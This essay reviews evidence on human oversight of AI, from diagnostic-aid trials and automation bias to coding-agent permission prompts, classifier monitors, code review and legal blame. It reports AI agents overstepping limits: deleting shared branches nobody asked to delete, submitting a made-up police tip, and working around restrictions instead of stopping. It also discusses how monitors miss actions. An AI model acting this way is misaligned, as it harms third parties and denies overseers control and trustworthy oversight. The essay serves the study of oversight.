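In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published the best-known trial of a language model as a diagnostic aid. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the other doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

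The researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, while the doctors decided for themselves what to ask, so the doctors may not have seen the answers that scored 92 per cent. Some of the loss probably occurred before they had any advice to accept or reject.

A second trial, with 92 doctors and five cases, tested decisions about treatment and care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, though those who had it spent about two minutes longer on each case. Here too, the doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, which scored about the same.

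*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one doctor did worse with the tool. The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the tool would have done alone and fill in the formula.

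| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The tool was right on 644 of 736 occasions, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting every answer. They kept 90 per cent of its right answers and corrected 34 per cent of its wrong ones. To do better than the tool alone despite the right answers they rejected, they would have had to correct at least 68 of its 92 errors, or 74 per cent.

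All 31 corrections in this experiment came from doctors who had been right before they saw the tool's answer. When the doctor and the tool were both wrong at first, the doctor never reached the right answer. Doctors may recover from such errors more often with real patients than on exam questions, because they can examine a patient again or order a test.

### Explanations

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people tell which of its answers to trust. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each pair of person and AI had a fair chance of beating either alone. The pairs often did, but the gain was no larger with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely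 to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, which raises *k* and lowers *c* in the formula.

The 106-experiment analysis found no significant effect of explanations either. In the update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over the unaided person, but they report no such link for gains over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This pattern would be expected if explanations mainly lead people to accept the AI's advice and the AI is usually right.

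The form of the explanation may matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several kinds of advice given to radiologists. Compared with no advice, a bare diagnosis raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but either result could be due to chance. A step-by-step account of the reasoning raised accuracy by about 12 points. This is a good result for explanations, but because the comparison is with unaided radiologists, it does not show that radiologists could tell sound reasoning from unsound.

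Source links can mislead in the same way as reasoning, although they seem easier to check. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether each source supported the tool's answer.

| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported the tool | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, tool right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
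| Doctor right at first, tool wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources helped when it showed that an answer was unsupported. When a source appeared to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up a correct answer of their own. The researchers did not control which answers appeared supported, so harder questions may account for part of the difference. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

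### Showing confidence

A tool can also show how uncertain its predictions are, so that people know when to rely on their own judgement. The 106-experiment analysis found no significant effect from doing so. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment helps to explain why. The AI gave its predictions as probabilities, so radiologists could see which were uncertain, and those were the cases in which it made their assessments worse. An uncertain prediction should have changed their minds very little, but they treated it as fresh evidence.

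With language models, the problem is often that the wording does not match the model's confidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a language model's standard explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps only as far as the model's confidence is a sound guide to its accuracy, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer will still mislead people.

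### Answering first

People who have to answer before seeing a machine's advice will notice when it disagrees with them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked about 200 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than showing them the advice and an explanation immediately. People still sometimes followed wrong advice, however, and they least liked the designs that worked best.

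People using a tool need to follow its right advice as well as reject its wrong advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI, and some had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice. This group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first raised *c* but lowered *k*, and with an accurate tool the second change can easily outweigh the first.

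A 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues compared showing clinicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with a language model, which gave its own opinion and then summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75 per cent that clinicians scored with only conventional resources, but neither beat the 90 per cent that the AI scored alone.

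Answering first also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone. Chanda and colleagues needed this record to calculate how their doctors responded to right and wrong advice. A bank could ask its clerks to answer first on a sample of applications, even if doing so for all of them would take too long.

### Giving each case to one party

If people are bad at combining their own judgement with a tool's, an organisation can assign each case to one or the other instead. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether the AI, the radiologist, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction should decide each case. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the best plan would leave about half of the cases to the AI alone if missing a diagnosis was considered serious enough. Radiologists would decide the rest, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This plan would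 reduce errors compared with radiologists working alone and save about half of their time.

This result is a calculation, and nobody has yet tested the plan with real radiologists. They might behave differently if they knew that the AI had low confidence on every case they received. They would also lose the ordinary cases that keep their skills in practice. Sorting cases by the AI's confidence also means that no person reviews its confident mistakes.

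Other evidence for dividing the work is limited but mostly favourable. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the combination did better than the better partner alone, but this could be due to chance. In the larger update, experiments that divided the work had better results relative to both the unaided person and the better partner. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so this does not show that the division caused the improvement.

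The strongest evidence that changing who reads which scans can work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

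*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
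| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the new arrangement was no more than 20 per cent worse, and it did. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

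The MASAI trial measured how radiologists and AI performed together in actual screening, which laboratory experiments on automation bias in mammography cannot do. Radiologists who follow some wrong suggestions can still find more cancers overall if the AI points out enough cancers they would have missed. But the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI's sorting of the examinations and how much from its marks on the images.

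The Swedish trial also had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI would have alone. It does show that the new arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists did, while requiring little more than half the reading. The programme also kept a radiologist on every examination, including those the AI classified as safe. A bank that lets its model approve every low-risk loan has nobody checking those loans, and would need a clerk to review a random sample of them to find out what the model gets wrong.

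## What changes when the machine is an AI agent?

The software in the Swedish trial only sorted and marked scans for radiologists. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out many steps without being told to take each one. If the bank tells an agent to clear a backlog of 40 loan applications, the agent may look up credit records, email applicants for missing payslips, correct what look like typing errors and draft the decisions. Any of these steps can do harm before the clerk has a decision to check.

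Most of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them at scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface.

### Many actions instead of one output

A loan clerk makes one decision per applicant, but an agent's user has to watch a sequence of actions, and small risks add up over the sequence. If an agent takes 200 actions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. A user who checks every action will find nothing wrong 999 times in 1,000, and people often miss things that rare.

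Sometimes a failure results from a combination of actions, none of them wrong by itself. Suppose the bank's agent copies customer records into a temporary folder to work on them, and an hour later shares that folder with a contractor who needs another file in it. A clerk could reasonably approve either action alone, but together they give the contractor access to the customer records.

The agent's record of its written reasoning, plans, commands and results would reveal the problem, but it is usually far too long to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a search for test runs in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Reading all 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years.

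*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who wants the task done must also judge whether each step is safe. A bank can pay a second clerk to check the first one's loans, but a developer working alone with a coding agent has nobody else to check the agent's steps, and every refusal delays the developer's own work.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

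Many agents ask permission before they do anything risky. A coding agent, for example, shows the developer a command and waits for a click. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, another AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block risky actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

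A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, and the classifier's rate stayed flat throughout.

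The fall looks like the decline in vigilance among wartime radar operators, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The experiment probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers did not own the code and lost nothing by approving a bad command, so clicking through was fairly reasonable by Moray and Inagaki's standard. But a developer who has used an agent safely for months may trust it more than a paid tester does.

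The classifier's 89 per cent also calls for some caution. Anthropic built the classifier and was justifying a product change that lets the agent work longer without interruption. If the planted commands resembled those the classifier was designed to block, the figure overstates its performance. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. The March report does give a false-alarm rate for ordinary use, where the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions.

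None of these objections comes close to explaining the whole gap. To match the classifier, people would have to stop six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

### How the classifier did on real mistakes

In March, Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In one incident of this type, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and the agent deleted copies on the shared server. The classifier missed 17 per cent of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

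These cases cannot show whether people would have done better, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Some are therefore in the collection because a person caught them. The company said the classifier does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and repeated that advice in August.

The August article also examines sessions from May and June that an automated safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the classifier. Unlike the experiment, these sessions come from real projects. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

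### What a second check adds

An organisation could keep both the classifier and the person, hoping that each would catch what the other missed. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
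| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The person alone stops 143 commands, and the classifier alone stops 937, or 89.0 per cent. Together they stop 943, or 89.6 per cent, so adding the person to the classifier stops six more commands.

If people's misses were independent of the classifier's, people would have stopped about 16 (13.6 per cent) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They stopped 6 (about 5 per cent), and a number that low would rarely occur by chance. Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and the classifier, which is the problem Leveson saw in having several teams write the same program.

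The extra catches also take a lot of time. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), people would have to read about 1,053,000 prompts to add 6 catches, or roughly 175,000 prompts per catch. At five seconds a prompt, each extra catch would take about 240 hours of reading.

In real work, a person might add more than the testers did. According to the March report, when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. Users know what they meant to authorise, but the testers could not contribute this knowledge because they had no project of their own.

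### People reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the August article. If nearly all commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, so this figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the correct response to them was known.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives once, and covers many later actions, so finding a mistake in it saves a lot of work. But the two rates measure different things, because a user can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

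Interviews with developers fit this pattern. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched it work. Several divided their tasks into small pieces, which made the results easier to test and left less to watch. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers did much of their supervision while planning, so they would have less to supervise later.

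This strategy can fail because an agent may not follow its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often assumed that the agent had done what the plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The user could not have learned from an approved plan to "clean up old branches" that the agent was about to delete the shared copies. Only the command itself showed that, and people approve 97 per cent of what they see at that stage.

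Developers do not seem to want more prompts. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

### What experienced users do

The February 2026 autonomy study shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with practice. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with long experience do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

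Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. In policy terms, these users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, because a user who approves each command can correct the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt it.

However, the rise in interruptions is only weak evidence of good oversight. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The study does not show what share of dangerous actions the interruptions stopped. People who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

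Most turns are too short to supervise meaningfully, with a median length of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user is unlikely to watch the screen for that long, so supervising the longest turns mostly means reviewing the result.

Human involvement was also less common on more complex tasks. On the company's programming interface, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. One reason is that complex tasks take more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

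The agent can also involve the person by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Asking helps when the agent is unsure in the cases where it is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as deleting shared branches because the instruction seemed clear.

Only 0.8 per cent of the nearly one million actions sampled in the study seemed irreversible, by Claude's own classification, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

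### When work arrives faster than review

Even if every developer approved commands carefully, colleagues would still have to review the finished code. In most software companies, a developer submits a change as a pull request, which someone else checks before it becomes part of the program, but agents write changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. Staff took ten months to reach that target. By then the whole company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

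| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages and volumes share the same starting point, the total number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

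Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers later had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. Perhaps the automated reviews replaced the missing human ones, or many of the human ones had never caught much. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss outages and slow-growing problems, such as code that nobody can maintain. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

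In public software projects, the heaviest users of AI show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most signs of automation, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such AI agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

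*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had a lot of code to review. They described fatigue and reviews that became shallow or were skipped. Many also used AI to help them understand changes or decide which ones deserved attention. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

Reviewing machine output all day can also be unsatisfying work. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share findings with colleagues made the work more interesting and less lonely, but the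 tutors still doubted that it had any effect. The lecturer had used their corrections to update the assistant only once, and a better interface could not provide the missing feedback.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems come from more than a shortage of time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about plant operators' fading skills to anyone who approves an agent's steps. With less practice in looking for evidence and questioning answers, people rely more on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary.

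AI agents add a feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers of AI systems often train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful checking less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers count approval as success and users approve work without checking it.

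The evidence for this thesis is uneven. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in the prompt experiment fits fatigue, which a break might cure, and does not show that people lost an ability. Some developers report knowing their own programs less well. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a tiny change had taken a long time because the developer had not written the code. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of 21 users worried about losing their understanding of the code. But developers who never wrote the code have not forgotten it, and the Air France co-pilots likewise lacked knowledge they had never learned. The colonoscopy studies also provide only weak evidence of lost skill. The feedback loop is a reasoned prediction that nobody has yet demonstrated in a deployed agent.

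Other research describes developers as firmly in charge. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 observed work sessions and 99 survey responses. The developers planned carefully, ran only a few tasks at a time and kept agents away from the most important parts of their programs, although they did not always read the code. These results are a year old, however, and developers may have kept control partly because agents then could not do the complex work.

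The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people can judge a page of search results before acting on it, whereas they have to authorise each of an agent's steps while it is working. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The autonomy study suggests that users do adapt, by approving less and interrupting more, but not that they get better at catching mistakes.

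Better explanations and logs will not solve the problem, they argue, because these help only a person who still has the attention and knowledge to use them. No display will make someone alert at the end of a long session. This is their strongest reply to objections, and it fits the disappointing results of experiments with explanations.

The remaining objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as agents become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people want. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that a common way of pursuing it is to train agents on human ratings, which get worse as the raters' judgment declines.

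The prompt experiment suggests another reply, which is to stop asking people to do a job that a classifier does far better. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending automated checks where no judgement is needed. But somebody still has to decide what the classifier should block, and somebody has to notice when it fails. Bainbridge described the same problem with automatic alarms. A person who no longer sees any commands is badly placed to solve it.

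### A false police tip, found 72 days later

Some agents work with nobody watching. On 18 July 2026, an automated process at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's models, make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in and submitted the page's form with an invented statement from someone who recalled seeing a person matching "the description", although the page did not describe a suspect.

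According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. In another test, a clear instruction also failed. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted a form several times, apparently because it mistook the last button for a step before a confirmation page. The mistake is similar to a pilot misjudging an autopilot's mode, except that here the machine misread the interface.

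Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company stopped the automated process only when it discovered the tip. Until then, the same gap in the instructions could have produced more false submissions. The tip did no known harm because the police website marked it as spam and investigators never received it.

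Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. The company said the actions had minimal real-world impact, while the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control limited the harm, and the delay did not affect it.

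A permission prompt could have stopped the tip before it was sent, but only if somebody had been there to read it and had recognised one police form among the many pages the model visited. Reading the transcripts later caught the mistake without anyone having to watch the model work, but by then the tip had been in the police records for weeks.

Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also tested automatic blocking tools on the cases it had disclosed, and the tools stopped every one. Because the company already knew about those cases, the test is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a kind of mistake that nobody has found yet.

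## Who is held responsible when the person in the loop fails?

Nobody was watching the model that sent the false police tip, so the criticism went to the company. Most organisations do assign someone to watch the system, and that person is an obvious one to blame when it fails.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person in the loop to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

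Elish draws mainly on American news coverage of well-known accidents. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Even the President's Commission, which criticized the plant, reported that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Coverage of Air France 447 likewise began with the pilots' confusion, and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew the speed probes could ice up and had begun to replace them. The aircraft that crashed still had the old probes.

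Aviation rules also concentrate responsibility on the pilot. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the computers control. Elish adds that, for certification purposes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

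Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 overdoses became public, the *New York Times* headline attributed them to a computer mistake. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and partly because the operator could not have known the machine had malfunctioned.

A few accidents chosen to illustrate an idea cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. They also don't establish how little control an operator must have had for the blame to be unfair.

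### The prosecution in Tempe

The Tempe crash is a harder case for Elish's idea because the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had some control and was looking towards a phone. But within days, before investigators had published anything about the car's software, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least one year, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The court could later reduce the felony conviction to a misdemeanour.

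Uber faced no criminal charges because an Arizona prosecutor concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash, and it closed its Arizona test programme the same spring. It sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020.

The criminal blame fell on one person, as Elish had feared, although the company faced other consequences. Vasquez bore some responsibility, since the job was mainly to watch the road. But nobody was prosecuted for Uber's decisions about crew size and emergency braking, which may also have contributed to Herzberg's death. Prosecutors can prove negligence more easily against a driver recorded on video than against managers whose decisions involved several teams.

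### Does blame make people more careful?

The case for naming a responsible person is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. In the earlier example of an error that costs 50,000 dollars, a check costs the operator one dollar and saves somebody else 40 dollars on average. Checking would also be worthwhile for the operator if they bore more than 2.5 per cent of the loss, so even a mild penalty might be enough.

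However, a penalty does not help an operator who has too little time or information to catch the error. The example assumes that a check catches 80 per cent of errors. A check that caught only 1 per cent would save 50 cents on average, so it would not be worth a dollar even to someone who bore the whole loss.

In the experiments on automation bias, holding people accountable had mixed effects, and a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock helps to explain why. People tend to think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they cannot guess. A prosecution after a fatal crash is a poor way to create those conditions because it begins with the outcome. Regular reviews of how operators work would come closer to creating them.

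A loan clerk who is blamed only for defaults may refuse every doubtful applicant, just as designers who are blamed when an alarm misses a real problem tend to set its threshold too low.

### Horizon: when courts trusted the computer

Nobody disputed that the car's software in Tempe had failed to recognise a pedestrian, whereas in the British Post Office scandal, courts convicted people because they accepted that the computer had worked correctly.

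Subpostmasters run local post offices, and from 1999 the Post Office had them use Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster liable, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 (more than 50 a year), compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (about 8 a year).

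A change in the law made these convictions easier to obtain. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

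In principle, a defendant can easily challenge this presumption, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. If the challenge succeeds, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the evidence is reliable. But a subpostmaster first needed some sign of a software fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

The presumption saves courts a lot of time, and most computers do work correctly most of the time. But a computer that is nearly always right can still be wrong in many of the cases that reach a court. Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year money really goes missing at 10 of 10,000 branches and a software fault creates a false shortfall at another 10. The system is correct for 99.9 per cent of branches, yet half of the subpostmasters it reports as having a shortfall have lost no money. A court therefore needs to know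 how often the software creates false shortfalls and how often real ones occur.

In December 2019 a High Court judge concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* on Bentham's Gaze. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in a single Act.

Many subpostmasters noticed that the machine's figures were wrong and reported it, as organisations want a human reviewer to do. Their reports were useless because the people with the power to act believed the figures.

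The presumption still appears to be in force. The Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence in January 2025 on whether to change it, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). Reform seems to have gone no further. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's concern that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. This concern is reasonable for a breath-test machine, but weaker for a national accounting system whose users keep reporting errors.

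### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets out in advance what human oversight must involve. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the rules would normally cover a loan desk like the one in the earlier examples.

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

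The article then lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do.

| Ability required by Article 14 | Example at the loan desk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that scores are less reliable for people who have just arrived in the country |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias) | Remembering, after hundreds of sensible scores, that the next may be wrong |
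| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 30 is a rank or a 30 per cent chance of default |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving an applicant whom the model would decline |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Pausing automatic approvals |

Providers have to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The rule is more specific for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces: at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could do serious harm.

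*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, report this and suspend use. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

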